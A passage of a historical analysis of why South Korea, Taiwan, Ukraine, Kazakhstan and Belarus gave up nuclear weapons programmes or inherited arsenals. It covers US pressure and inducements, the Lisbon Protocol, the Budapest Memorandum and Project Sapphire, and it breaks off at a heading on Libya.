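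Ford's promise to keep troops in South Korea was an unusual reward, since the troops were already there. It removed the fear that the Americans would leave, which their own threats had increased. By Pauly's reasoning about coercion, Park had little reason to comply unless he believed compliance would preserve the alliance. The reassurance was probably necessary, but only because the threat was so serious.

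Inducements are even harder to credit in Taiwan's case. The United States increased its demands while preparing to withdraw the largest benefit it provided. Taiwan complied in 1977 to protect its electricity programme, and again in 1988 after an informer exposed its weapons work. *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* (Kerr 2019) attributes both allies' renunciations to American pressure, and the cables largely support this. The benefits still mattered, because the United States could only threaten to take away reactors, arms and troops that it had provided.

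Rewards more plausibly explain what happened afterwards in South Korea. Lodal and Elliott had predicted that cancelling the French plant would not change Park's motives, and his behaviour after 1976 confirmed this. The hedging subsided after the United States put its nuclear umbrella in writing, Carter's troop withdrawal ended and Reagan gave Chun his assurance. South Korea also changed rulers at the same time, so the guarantee cannot be the whole explanation. Some experiments continued, and in 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a tiny quantity of plutonium in 1982.

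Taiwan has continued to forgo nuclear weapons even though its American security guarantee was never restored. The Americans secured this outcome by removing the reactor that could have supplied plutonium, and Taiwan later agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. South Korea made a similar pledge in a 1992 joint declaration with North Korea, but it never accepted such a ban in its nuclear agreements with the United States. It now exports reactors, and its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States relaxed some limits on its work with nuclear fuel. Burr cites one Korean estimate that the country could build a bomb in about eighteen months. South Korea's restraint still depends on confidence in the American alliance, and many South Koreans now favour a bomb of their own.

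## Ukraine gives up the Soviet arsenal on its soil, 1990 to 1996

Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, which stopped before either had a bomb, Ukraine had thousands of finished nuclear weapons on its territory when it declared independence in August 1991. Russia, the neighbour Ukraine feared most, wanted the warheads for itself.

### The weapons and the launch orders

Most of the long-range warheads sat on 176 intercontinental missiles, which Soviet planners had aimed at the United States. The 130 SS-19s carried six warheads each and the 46 newer SS-24s carried ten each, for a total of 1,240. Ukraine also had 44 strategic bombers and several hundred nuclear cruise missiles for them. In *The Trilateral Process*, Pifer (2011), who took part in the negotiations as an American diplomat, puts the whole arsenal at about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined, and another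 2,500 tactical weapons for use on the battlefield.

Ukraine also had part of the industry that made these weapons. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk, now Dnipro, had built the SS-24s as well as the heavier SS-18s deployed in Russia. But Ukraine had no plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and no test site.

Moscow kept operational control of the weapons. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) explains that Soviet engineers had built the missile force as a single system, with underground cables leading to Moscow. When the Soviet Union ended in December 1991, its last president, Mikhail Gorbachev, handed the launch codes to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia. Most of the former republics formed a loose association, the Commonwealth of Independent States, which took nominal command of the strategic forces. Its members agreed that Yeltsin would decide on any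 nuclear launch with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

Ukraine gradually took over everything except the launch system. In April 1992 its defence ministry claimed "administrative control" of the strategic forces, and bomber crews and missile troops began to swear loyalty to Ukraine. By mid-1993 the guards at the warhead stores had done so too. Both governments said that a launch now required orders from the Russian headquarters and from the Ukrainian president, but Ukraine probably had no technical means of stopping a launch its president had not ordered. At a meeting of experts that President Leonid Kravchuk called in April 1992, the head of a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems said that nobody could add a blocking device without Russian consent.

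### The Lisbon Protocol

In July 1990, while Ukraine was still a Soviet republic, its parliament, the Rada, adopted a declaration of sovereignty stating that Ukraine would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. One reason was the 1986 reactor accident at Chernobyl, which had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear and against the government in Moscow that had mishandled it. Supporters of independence also believed that Ukraine could not be fully independent if it kept a nuclear force. Volodymyr Vasylenko, a diplomat who helped write the declaration, argued that such a force would always depend on Russian technology and control systems.

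The United States wanted only one nuclear state to emerge from the Soviet Union. A few senior officials, including Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, disagreed at first because they thought nuclear weapons might protect Ukraine from a resurgent Russia. Secretary of State James Baker feared nuclear rivalries between Russia and its neighbours, and his view prevailed. Ukraine was a new country in economic collapse, which gave him considerable leverage. American officials told the republics that diplomatic recognition depended on a pledge to disarm, and Baker later implied that aid did too.

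In December 1991 Kravchuk agreed to send the tactical weapons to Russia by July 1992 and to eliminate the strategic ones by the end of 1994. About half the tactical weapons had left when he halted the transfers early in 1992, saying he had no proof Russia was dismantling them. The two countries were also quarrelling over the rest of the Soviet armed forces, and in February crews had flown six bombers from a Ukrainian base to Russia without permission. American intelligence analysts judged that Ukraine was seeking political leverage and did not want to keep the weapons, and Budjeryn thinks they were right. The Rada supported Kravchuk and for the first time demanded security guarantees as a condition of disarming.

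Russia agreed in April to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling, and the transfers resumed. In early May Kravchuk told reporters in Washington that about half the tactical weapons had left Ukraine. The next day he announced that all of them had, except those belonging to the disputed Black Sea Fleet. Either his defence ministry had not informed him or the Russians had removed the weapons without telling Ukraine. Ukraine had received no payment for them, which became a grievance in the later talks.

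The strategic weapons raised a legal problem. In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed START I, a treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear forces, but the Soviet Union broke up before either side ratified it. The missiles were now in four countries, and American inspectors needed each government's consent to visit them. Yet if Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the treaty as Soviet successors, they might also claim the Soviet Union's status as a nuclear state under the NPT.

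American diplomats drafted a protocol to prevent this, and the five governments signed it in Lisbon on 23 May 1992. Article I made all four former Soviet states parties to START I. Article V required Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". START I only required reductions, so the United States also obtained letters from the leaders of those three states promising to eliminate every nuclear weapon on their territory within seven years.

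Ukraine's foreign minister, Anatoliy Zlenko, signed only after a difficult phone call from Baker. The historian George Bogden, writing in the online magazine Persuasion (2022), says Ukraine had asked for a guarantee comparable to NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Baker refused because he expected other former Soviet republics to ask for the same.

Ukraine did gain some bargaining power. Later in 1992 the Russian parliament ratified START I on condition that it take effect only once the three other states had joined the NPT. By declining to vote, the Rada could now delay a treaty that both Washington and Moscow wanted.

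### A claim of ownership

The Lisbon Protocol did not settle who owned the warheads. Yuri Kostenko, Ukraine's environment minister, led the parliamentary working group on the subject. In September 1992 he told an audience in Washington what the Rada would require before it voted:

- recognition that Ukraine owned the weapons on its territory
- American money to cover the cost of dismantling them
- the return of the uranium and plutonium in the warheads, for use in power stations or for sale
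- firm security guarantees from the United States and the other nuclear powers.

The Foreign Ministry adopted a milder version of this position in December. It stated that Ukraine had the right to own all components of the warheads but had chosen not to seek control of the explosive devices. Ownership mattered to Kravchuk mainly because an owner could expect compensation for giving something up. Ukrainian documents introduced in *Security for Disarmament* (Budjeryn, 2018) show that his government also cared about the principle of ownership, because it wanted equal standing with Russia as a Soviet successor.

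Russian negotiators answered that a state owning nuclear weapons could not join the NPT as a non-nuclear member. Under the treaty, only states that exploded a device before 1967 count as nuclear states, and there is no category for a temporary owner. American officials largely agreed but avoided the argument, proposing that Ukraine had a right to the economic value of the highly enriched uranium, whoever owned the warheads. This allowed the United States to support the Ukrainian demand for money without recognising another nuclear state.

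Ukrainian politicians grew more assertive during 1993. In April, 162 of the Rada's 450 deputies signed a statement calling Ukraine a nuclear state. In early July the Rada voted 226 to 15 for a foreign policy doctrine that claimed ownership of the weapons but promised not to use them. The Russian parliament then voted unanimously that Sevastopol, the Ukrainian port where the Black Sea Fleet was based, belonged to Russia. Kravchuk soon said that START I did not cover the SS-24s and that Ukraine would keep them.

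The warheads needed regular servicing by their Russian manufacturers. Ukrainian leaders worried that Russia could withhold this service and leave them with unsafe weapons. Ukraine could also threaten to withhold maintenance, because Russia relied on the Dnipropetrovsk factory to maintain some of its own missiles.

Yeltsin and Kravchuk seemed to settle the matter on 3 September 1993 at Massandra, in Crimea. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia within two years after the Rada ratified START I and the Lisbon Protocol. Russia would return the uranium as reactor fuel, after deducting the cost of converting it. In a separate agreement, Russia would write off $2.5 billion of Ukraine's energy debt in return for Ukraine's share of the Black Sea Fleet.

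Both agreements collapsed almost immediately. The Russian draft covered "all" nuclear warheads in Ukraine, but the Ukrainians wanted to limit it to those covered by START I, which in their view excluded the SS-24s. One of Kravchuk's advisers reportedly crossed out the word "all", and the two sides still dispute whether he did so before or after they finalised the text. Kravchuk's critics at home also complained that he had given up too much for too little.

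On 18 November the Rada ratified START I but rejected Article V of the Lisbon Protocol, the promise to join the NPT. It offered to lift its reservations in return for security guarantees and compensation.

### The Trilateral Statement and its payments

President Bill Clinton's administration began to change its approach before Massandra. Until June 1993 the United States would pay for dismantling only after the Rada had approved both START I and the NPT. It then offered to start paying as soon as Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles. It also proposed closer political and economic relations. Until then it had talked to Ukraine about little besides nuclear weapons, and Rose Gottemoeller, who worked on Ukraine at the White House, observed that this emphasis had persuaded some Ukrainians that the weapons were valuable for getting attention.

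After Massandra, American officials took a leading role in the talks. Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine agreed to send all its nuclear warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return it would receive reactor fuel, American help with the cost of dismantling, and security assurances once it joined the NPT.

The fuel came from the warheads' uranium. One kilogram of bomb-grade uranium, once diluted, makes roughly 25 kilograms of reactor fuel. The United States had already agreed to buy fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, in a programme that eventually cost about $17 billion. American officials told Russia that Ukraine had to receive fair compensation for its share of the uranium. Ukrainian scientists who had held Soviet security clearances knew how much material each type of warhead contained, which made it possible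 to calculate the amount due.

Russia's nuclear ministry could not afford to make fuel for Ukraine until it earned money from the American sales, so the United States advanced it $60 million. The annex to the Trilateral Statement set out a first exchange, in which Ukraine would transfer at least 200 warheads within ten months and receive fuel assemblies containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. A secret part of the agreement also provided compensation for the tactical weapons Ukraine had given up in 1992.

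Russia also forgave debts for oil and gas. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes of "mountains of debt" in *The Truth About Ukraine's Decision to Give Up Its Nukes* (2024) but gives no total. The $2.5 billion discussed at Massandra was the price of ships in a failed deal, but it suggests how much Ukraine owed. Clinton also promised to ask the International Monetary Fund and the leading industrial countries to help pay for Ukraine's future energy imports.

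The United States provided dismantling aid through the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the two senators who started it in 1991 to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. A June 1996 White House fact sheet, reproduced with the US Department of State's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994), records how this aid grew.

| Benefit | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Compensation for the uranium in the warheads, starting with 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | Fuel rods, on a schedule agreed with Russia |
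| Energy debt | Forgiveness of debts for Russian oil and gas | Russia forgave the debts |
| Dismantling aid | At least $175 million | Almost $400 million committed by April 1996 |
| Security | Assurances once Ukraine joined the NPT | The Budapest Memorandum, December 1994 |

The dismantling money paid for removing warheads, destroying silos and bombers, and housing officers who had lost their posts. Ukraine would otherwise have had to finance all of this itself, so the money did not make it much richer. The fuel was worth more to the country, which depended heavily on nuclear power. According to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024), the rods supplied electricity for the next decade. Ukraine also received general economic aid from the United States, which Bogden says reached $700 million by 1994.

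Fuel suited this kind of bargain because Russia could deliver it in instalments as the warheads arrived. If Russia had stopped supplying fuel, Ukraine could have stopped sending warheads. By July 1994 Ukraine had transferred 307 strategic warheads, and by 1 June 1996 none remained in Ukraine. It destroyed the last missile silo in 2001. Ukraine could not exchange warheads for security promises in stages like this, because it would need the promises most after the last warhead had gone.

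### The Budapest Memorandum

The Rada lifted its conditions on START I after the Trilateral Statement but still would not join the NPT. Leonid Kuchma, a former director of the Dnipropetrovsk missile factory, defeated Kravchuk in the 1994 presidential election. That August he visited a missile base and said he meant to keep the SS-24s but fit them with conventional warheads. By September, however, an American envoy who had come to urge Ukraine to join the NPT thought Ukrainian leaders had already decided to join. Ukraine was suffering from hyperinflation and needed large loans from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States had great influence.

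The Ukrainian government asked for a separate document, signed at the highest level, to contain the security promises from January. This gave Kuchma something to show the Rada, which voted to join the NPT on 16 November. On 5 December he signed the Budapest Memorandum with Clinton, Yeltsin and the British prime minister, John Major. The United States, Russia and Britain undertook to:

1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
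2. refrain from the threat or use of force against its territorial integrity or political independence, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the United Nations Charter
3. refrain from economic coercion designed to make Ukraine subordinate its sovereign rights to their interests
4. seek immediate action by the UN Security Council to assist Ukraine if it became the victim of aggression, or a threat of aggression, involving nuclear weapons
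5. refrain from using nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear state
6. consult one another if a question arose about these commitments.

Only the promise to consult was new. The first three commitments repeated parts of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on relations between European states. The UN Charter already prohibited the use of force, and the promises about nuclear weapons already applied to all non-nuclear members of the NPT.

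James Timbie, an adviser at the State Department, had proposed this combination in 1992. Baker accepted it because it would only restate existing US commitments. Britain took part because it, the United States and Russia were the three governments that formally held the NPT's documents.

The fourth commitment only requires the signatories to seek Security Council action if Ukraine faces aggression involving nuclear weapons. Kaplan describes it more broadly, as a general duty to go to the council. Russia has a veto there, so Ukraine could expect little from the commitment if Russia was the attacker.

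*Budapest Memorandum at 25* (Budjeryn and Bunn, 2020) reports Timbie's recollection that Ukrainian leaders pressed hard for strong, legally binding guarantees. Kravchuk told Clinton in 1993 that he feared the break-up of his country, and mentioned Donetsk as one region that might seek autonomy. Neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration would accept a treaty, which would have needed the Senate's consent. Their lawyers checked the wording to keep the commitments political, and American officials always said "assurances", reserving "guarantees" for obligations like those to NATO allies.

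The Ukrainian and Russian texts use the word for guarantees. The three language versions are equally valid, so a Ukrainian citizen could fairly say the country had received security guarantees in writing. Clinton and Yeltsin had encouraged this impression in January by speaking of "full guarantees of security", according to the American record that Kaplan quotes. But the word does not create a duty to defend Ukraine, because none of the six commitments includes one in any language.

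American officials intended the memorandum to be only politically binding, while Ukraine had sought a legal obligation throughout. The memorandum's title does not settle whether it is legally binding, since under international law an agreement can be a treaty whatever its signatories call it. A legally binding memorandum would have given Ukraine a better legal claim against Russia but would not have obliged the United States or Britain to fight.

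Ukraine had also hoped for commitments from all five nuclear powers, but China and France did not sign the memorandum. French President François Mitterrand warned Kuchma, "Young man, you will be tricked", according to Bogden.

Budjeryn finds that Ukrainian leaders knew how weak the promises were. The NPT allows a member to withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests. In the law by which Ukraine joined the treaty, the Rada declared that it would regard the threat or use of force against Ukraine by a nuclear state, or economic coercion by one, as such an event. Ukraine thus kept a legal right to reconsider, but it would have no nuclear weapons left by 1996.

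Kaplan concludes from the declassified records that the assurances were "more a bonus than an essential element", and that Ukraine would have given up the weapons without them. The records support his view of the presidents. Kravchuk told Clinton and Yeltsin that there was no alternative to disarmament. The Rada was harder to persuade. It had demanded guarantees since April 1992, and it refused to join the NPT even after the Trilateral Statement had settled the payments. The memorandum probably mattered most in getting the Rada to approve the NPT.

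### Could Ukraine have kept a usable arsenal?

The political scientist John Mearsheimer made the best-known argument for keeping the weapons in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, published in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 1993. He argued that Ukraine could not defend itself against Russia with conventional forces and that no outside power would give it a meaningful guarantee, so nuclear weapons were its only reliable deterrent. He thought the United States should have quietly encouraged Ukraine to build a nuclear force from the start. He was right about the guarantee, but he also expected Ukraine to keep its weapons whatever other states did, and it joined the NPT about eighteen months later.

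Kostenko proposed that Ukraine keep part of the arsenal as a hedge until it had found another way to protect itself. In a later history of the negotiations, he argued that Ukraine had given up too much, too quickly. Dmytro Pavlychko, who chaired the Rada's foreign relations committee, wanted to eliminate the SS-19s over seven years and the SS-24s over the next seven, and only then join the NPT. Budjeryn finds no sign that either man thought of the missiles as a military deterrent, but General Volodymyr Tolubko, a Rada deputy who had commanded a missile division, did. He argued that a nuclear force would cost less than modernising a large conventional army.

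The usual objection, that Ukraine lacked launch control, is weaker than it seems. Budjeryn and Bunn judge that Ukraine had the scientific capacity to develop the missing parts of a weapons programme fairly quickly. Pifer, who defends the 1994 agreement, told Bogden he believed Ukraine had the expertise to overcome the control problem "had it so decided". Ukrainian troops guarded the warheads, Ukrainian firms had designed the guidance systems, and there were reports at the time that Ukraine was trying to gain control of the launch system.

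Upkeep was a more lasting problem. Shortly after independence, officers of the rocket army in Ukraine spent a day explaining to officials what an independent force would require. The warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years, and many would reach the end of it before 2000. Their tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion, decays and needs replacing. Without a test site or Soviet test data, Ukraine could not have been confident that replacement warheads would work. The missiles were less of a problem because Ukraine could build its own. Kaplan adds that Kravchuk and other politicians feared an accident like Chernobyl. A warhead's conventional explosive can detonate and scatter plutonium, although the warhead cannot melt down like a reactor.

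The officers' presentation implied costs of billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions. In Benson and Wen's bargaining model, described earlier, Ukraine faced a high cost (c) even though it had inherited finished bombs. The government never published the review, perhaps because publishing it would have weakened its bargaining position, as the model would predict.

Ukraine would also have had to pay these costs while isolated. In February 1993 its Foreign Ministry warned that keeping the weapons would make the country a violator of the non-proliferation regime, and it later warned of sanctions. Tolubko admitted that Ukraine could not develop a nuclear programme independently and proposed operating the weapons jointly with Russia, though a force that depended on Russian cooperation could hardly have deterred Russia. The ministry replied that Russia would agree only as part of a close political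 and military union, which most Ukrainian leaders were trying to avoid.

Bogden disputes the argument that keeping the weapons would have isolated Ukraine. He suggests Western governments might have come to see the country as "too nuclear to fail" and supported it to prevent a collapse. This is possible, but Kuchma's government needed loans in 1994 to stop hyperinflation, and it had little reason to expect them from those governments if it refused their main demand.

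Ukraine could probably have built a usable nuclear force with many years and a great deal of money. During those years, Russia could have stopped servicing the warheads, cut gas supplies or used force before Ukraine could launch anything. Volodymyr Horbulin, Kuchma's national security adviser, later recalled that the country had lacked the time and the resources.

The negotiations give some support to Kostenko's case for disarming more slowly, which does not depend on building a nuclear force. In April 1993 Yeltsin was willing to discuss compensation only for the strategic warheads, and only as a gesture of goodwill. Nine months later, after the failure at Massandra and the Rada's rejection of Article V, Ukraine also obtained compensation for the tactical weapons it had already surrendered. The delays did not win Ukraine a security guarantee, however. Baker refused one in 1992, and Clinton's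 officials were still refusing in 1994, when Ukraine had much less to bargain with.

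## Kazakhstan and Belarus accept the same assurances, 1991 to 1996

Like Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991, but they gave them up with much less bargaining. Kazakhstan had 104 SS-18s, heavy intercontinental missiles carrying ten warheads each, and 40 bombers with 370 nuclear cruise missiles. Together these carried 1,410 warheads, the fourth-largest arsenal in the world. Belarus had 81 SS-25s, single-warhead missiles on mobile launchers, and more than 100 tactical weapons. These counts come from Budjeryn, who used the three countries' archives to compare their decisions.

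Neither government could launch the nuclear weapons on its territory, because Moscow kept operational control, as it did in Ukraine. In a February 1992 cable published by the National Security Archive (2014), the American ambassador to Kazakhstan, William Courtney, reported that the country had a larger arsenal than Britain or China but did not control it. Most officers at the Kazakh missile and bomber bases were Slavs, and the new state could not count on their loyalty. Kazakhstan had uranium mines and a plant for making reactor fuel, but it could not enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or build a missile.

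### Semipalatinsk and the "temporary nuclear state"

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, on the Kazakh steppe, between 1949 and 1989, 116 of them above ground. People living nearby suffered high rates of cancer and miscarriage and an epidemic of suicides, according to Progressive Hub's *A conversation with Togzhan Kassenova about how Kazakhstan became a world leader*. In 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a movement against the tests. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the republic's leader, closed the site on 29 August 1991, exactly 42 years after the first explosion. Anger over Chernobyl strengthened the opposition in Ukraine and Belarus, but Suleimenov's movement was close to Nazarbayev, so he could decide how much weight to give it.

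Nazarbayev had wanted to hold the Soviet Union together, and he resented Russia for taking over its institutions, including its nuclear weapons. In November 1991 he proposed that Russia and Kazakhstan share control of the weapons, saying his country would not become a "nuclear hostage". The next month he privately assured Secretary of State Baker that Kazakhstan would join the NPT, and asked for American help in entering the United Nations. But he then told reporters that Kazakhstan would remain a nuclear state as long as Russia did.

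On 21 December 1991 Ukraine and Belarus committed themselves to joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Kazakhstan did not. The United States still recognised Kazakhstan four days later, along with the other republics. Secretary of State James Baker had made recognition conditional on a pledge to disarm, and he accepted a private one from Kazakhstan. He could no longer offer recognition as an inducement, and President Nazarbayev continued to bargain.

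When the French foreign minister asked in January whether Kazakhstan would join the NPT, Nazarbayev replied that of course it would, as a nuclear state. His officials made a legal argument that Kazakhstan, as a Soviet successor, was a "temporary" nuclear state until it chose to disarm. They based this on the many nuclear devices the Soviet Union had exploded in Kazakhstan before 1967, the NPT's cut-off for nuclear status. The head of the country's Center for Strategic Studies wrote one paper making this case. His daughter, Togzhan Kassenova, later wrote *Atomic Steppe*, a history of how Kazakhstan gave up the bomb, according to a review in Asian Review of Books.

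Budjeryn suggests that Nazarbayev was hedging, or wanted something to bargain with on his visit to Washington in May 1992. He had also noticed that the weapons kept the Americans interested in his country's other problems. She does not think he wanted a deterrent. The SS-18s were aimed at the United States, which he was courting, and Kazakhstan had no missile industry to help it retarget them. It bordered two nuclear powers, Russia and China, but had no obvious enemy. Baker told him in April 1992 that the NPT left no "third way" between nuclear and non-nuclear status.

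### Assurances from three powers

On 15 May 1992 Kazakhstan joined Russia and several other former Soviet republics in the Tashkent Collective Security Treaty, a military alliance. The next day Nazarbayev wrote to President Bush that the alliance had changed Kazakhstan's position and that Kazakhstan would join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. He still expected the United States to promise immediate assistance if anyone attacked or threatened his country. That would have been a guarantee, but Bush's officials offered only the assurances that every non-nuclear member of the NPT already had.

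Nazarbayev also proposed that the missiles stay in Kazakhstan under Russian control, and he took an officer of the Russian General Staff to Washington to help explain the idea. The NPT would have allowed this, just as it allowed the United States to keep nuclear weapons in allied countries. But the Bush administration wanted the missiles gone while Russia and its neighbours were still willing to move them. It was especially nervous about Kazakhstan because of the country's ties to the Islamic world and press reports, which the Kazakh government denied, that it had sold nuclear components to Iran.

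On 19 May Nazarbayev signed the disarmament letter that the United States required alongside the Lisbon Protocol. He had also come to Washington to sign an agreement with Chevron, which, according to Budjeryn, was looking to invest $50 billion over 40 years in the Tengiz oil field on the Caspian Sea. He told Bush that he wanted American companies to invest and American officers to train his army.

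At home this looked like a retreat. Nationalists protested outside parliament, and a former foreign minister, Mikhail Isinaliev, had begged Nazarbayev not to give in if he wanted Kazakhstan to survive as a state. Nazarbayev answered that Russia's nuclear umbrella, which came with the Tashkent treaty, was the best guarantee available. His government also released secret records of the Semipalatinsk tests. The Russian guarantee could reassure Kazakhs who worried about China, but it could not protect them from Russia.

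Kazakhstan's parliament ratified START I in July 1992, before any other signatory. It waited until 13 December 1993 to approve the NPT, with one deputy voting against, because the government wanted any concessions Ukraine won to apply to Kazakhstan too. A year later Kazakhstan and Belarus received the same assurances as Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum. In February 1995 China separately assured Kazakhstan that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against it, a pledge China had already made to all non-nuclear states. China did not offer to help Kazakhstan if another country attacked.

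### How the dismantlement money worked

Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, Congress set aside $400 million a year from the American defence budget for the former Soviet states. The money paid for technical help with disarmament, guarding nuclear material and converting military industry to civilian work. American officials first had to negotiate agreements with each government, so money announced in Washington could take years to reach a missile base.

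In November 1992 Senators Nunn and Lugar visited Nazarbayev, who asked how much money Kazakhstan could count on. Lugar mentioned $100 million to $200 million for destroying silos and missiles, and said more might be available for moving and storing warheads. Nazarbayev wanted Kazakh specialists to be trained as well as Russian ones. Three months later the general leading the American delegation on dismantlement reported that Kazakhstan had been quick and enthusiastic about the treaties but had signed no specific dismantlement agreements. According to The Diplomat's *How Did Kazakhstan Give Up the Bomb* (2022), all the weapons had gone to Russia by the end of 1995.

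### Project Sapphire

Kazakhstan also had bomb material that Moscow seems to have forgotten. In September 1993 Vitalii Mette, director of the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the east of the country, arranged to meet Andy Weber, an American diplomat, at the office of a hunting equipment company and told him that the plant had some uranium. Ulba had made fuel for Soviet reactors and was nearly bankrupt. In December a messenger passed Weber a note saying that the plant had 600 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. That was enough for about 20 bombs, and it had little protection. Kassenova recounts in *Project Sapphire* (2022) that the Kazakh leadership had decided to offer the uranium to the United States and deliberately chose this informal channel.

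The US government was slow to respond. Janet Bogue, a diplomat who worked on the case, told the oral history organisation ADST that officials at first did not believe the uranium was highly enriched. In February 1994 Nazarbayev agreed to let an American expert visit, and in March Weber and an engineer from the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee collected samples that confirmed the note. According to Tirpak's *Project Sapphire* (1995), an article in Air Force Magazine, the Americans decided against simply improving security at the plant because Kazakhstan could not afford to keep a secure store running and there were signs that Iran knew about the plant.

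Accounts of Russia's attitude differ. Kassenova describes indifference, but The Diplomat's *Project Sapphire 20 Years Later and Still Relevant* (2014) says that Russian officials denied the uranium existed and then contested the American plan to buy it. Tirpak adds that a junior official at the atomic energy ministry asked for a cut. Vice President Al Gore wrote to the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, wording the letter to avoid asking his permission. Chernomyrdin raised no objection when they met in June. Nazarbayev telephoned Yeltsin, who promised not to interfere.

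President Clinton authorised the operation on 7 October 1994. A team of 31 Americans flew in with portable equipment and worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November. They dried the uranium in ovens and packed it, 581 kilograms in all, into 448 shipping containers. On 20 and 21 November air force transport planes carried it to Delaware, refuelling in flight, and lorries took it on to Oak Ridge, where technicians would dilute it for use as reactor fuel.

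The American government never published the price it paid for the Ulba uranium. Frontline's *Project Sapphire* estimates $10 million to $20 million in cash and goods, while the broadcaster RFE/RL refers to tens of millions. The goods included medical supplies for the plant and the Semipalatinsk region, patrol vehicles and computers. The $17 billion American purchase of Russian weapons uranium worked out at $34,000 a kilogram. At that rate the Ulba uranium was worth just under $20 million, so Kazakhstan seems to have received roughly the uranium's commercial value, with little or no premium for keeping it away from other buyers.

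This uranium is better evidence of Kazakhstan's intentions than the missiles are. Kassenova points out that the government had no access to the weapons' controls but fully controlled its nuclear material, and that this material would have given a weapons programme a good start. Kazakhstan volunteered it before anyone had agreed a price. Afterwards Kazakh officials told the Americans about other dangers, including spent fuel that contained tonnes of plutonium. Ulba now hosts an International Atomic Energy Agency reserve of reactor fuel that opened in 2017, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*.

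### Belarus asks for nothing

The Chernobyl reactor stood about ten kilometres from the Belarusian border, and the wind carried most of the fallout north, contaminating about a fifth of the country. In July 1990, while still a Soviet republic, Belarus declared that it intended to become a nuclear-free zone. That summer it tried to join the NPT alongside Ukraine, but Moscow refused. The Belarusian foreign minister, Petr Kravchanka, then proposed a nuclear-free belt across central Europe, and in the same speeches appealed for help with the effects of the accident. Stanislau Shushkevich, the speaker of parliament, was a nuclear physicist who had entered politics through Chernobyl activism.

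Few politicians in Belarus shared the fear of Russia that had largely caused Ukraine to disarm slowly. Moderate nationalists held only 10 percent of the seats in parliament. The Communist majority saw little difference between Belarus and Russia, and welcomed Russian help with the cost of the huge Soviet military infrastructure on Belarusian soil. The tactical weapons left in the spring of 1992, and Belarus asked for nothing in return. In July it agreed to put the strategic missile divisions under Russian jurisdiction.

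The defence minister, Pavel Kazlousky, thought the West should offer a "sensible, civilized, political deal" first. Kravchanka told parliament that demands for compensation or guarantees were unnecessary, and Shushkevich called the debate something of a farce because Belarus had no control over the weapons. The few deputies who objected were mostly old Communists who wanted the Russian missiles to stay as a link with Moscow. James Goodby, who negotiated American aid agreements with all three states, compared the task in Belarus to "kicking open an open door". On 4 February 1993 Belarus became the first of the three to approve the NPT.

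The reward came afterwards. When Shushkevich visited Washington in July 1993, the United States committed a first $59 million in Nunn-Lugar aid.

Belarus was nevertheless the last of the three to clear its territory of nuclear weapons. Alexander Lukashenko, elected president in 1994 on a promise of closer ties with Russia, halted the withdrawal in July 1995 with 18 missiles left. He argued that moving them was pointless because the two countries would soon unite. The Russian defence minister went to Minsk that December and promised closer military cooperation, and after another delay the last missiles left by November 1996. American aid had little influence by then. Relations with Washington had worsened, and by the end of 1996 the United States had committed only $77 million of the $120 million available to Belarus.

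### Compared with Ukraine

| | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat from Russia | High, with disputes over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet | Some fear of domination, but a military alliance with Russia from May 1992 | Low, except among a nationalist minority |
| Opposition to disarmament | Strong in parliament, which held up both treaties | Protests and a few prominent critics with little power | A few deputies who wanted Russia's missiles to stay |
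| Most wanted from Washington | Security guarantees and compensation | Investment, political backing and a promise of defence | Help after Chernobyl and standing as a new state |

Belarus had decided to renounce nuclear weapons before anyone offered it a reward, and the aid only helped pay for carrying out that decision. Kazakhstan's motives are harder to judge. Nazarbayev dropped his claim to nuclear status in the same week that he went to Washington to sign the Chevron deal, which suggests that the investment mattered. But he had already given up the claim in a letter to Bush before he arrived, and he cited the alliance with Russia as his reason.

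According to Kassenova, in a talk summarised in VCDNP's *Atomic Steppe*, Kazakh leaders knew that a bid for nuclear status would jeopardise the security assurances, foreign investment and access to international institutions and markets they needed. *Sovereignty and trading states* (Bourdais Park and Chung, 2022) likewise treats Kazakhstan and Belarus as "trading states" that urgently needed to secure their sovereignty. Most of what they wanted was what recognised countries ordinarily have, so the American offer also contained a threat to withhold it. That threat probably hastened Kazakhstan's decision, but the outcome was already likely because Nazarbayev could not fire the weapons and had no adversary to target with them.

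American pressure probably had more effect on where the weapons went. Senior Soviet commanders had been willing to leave the weapons in place under Moscow's control, Nazarbayev proposed the same arrangement, and Lukashenko later tried to make it happen. Yeltsin wanted them back in Russia, so they might have left anyway. But without Washington's insistence, Kazakhstan could have joined the NPT with Russian missiles still in its silos.

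## Libya trades its programme for acceptance, and its ruler falls, 1999 to 2011

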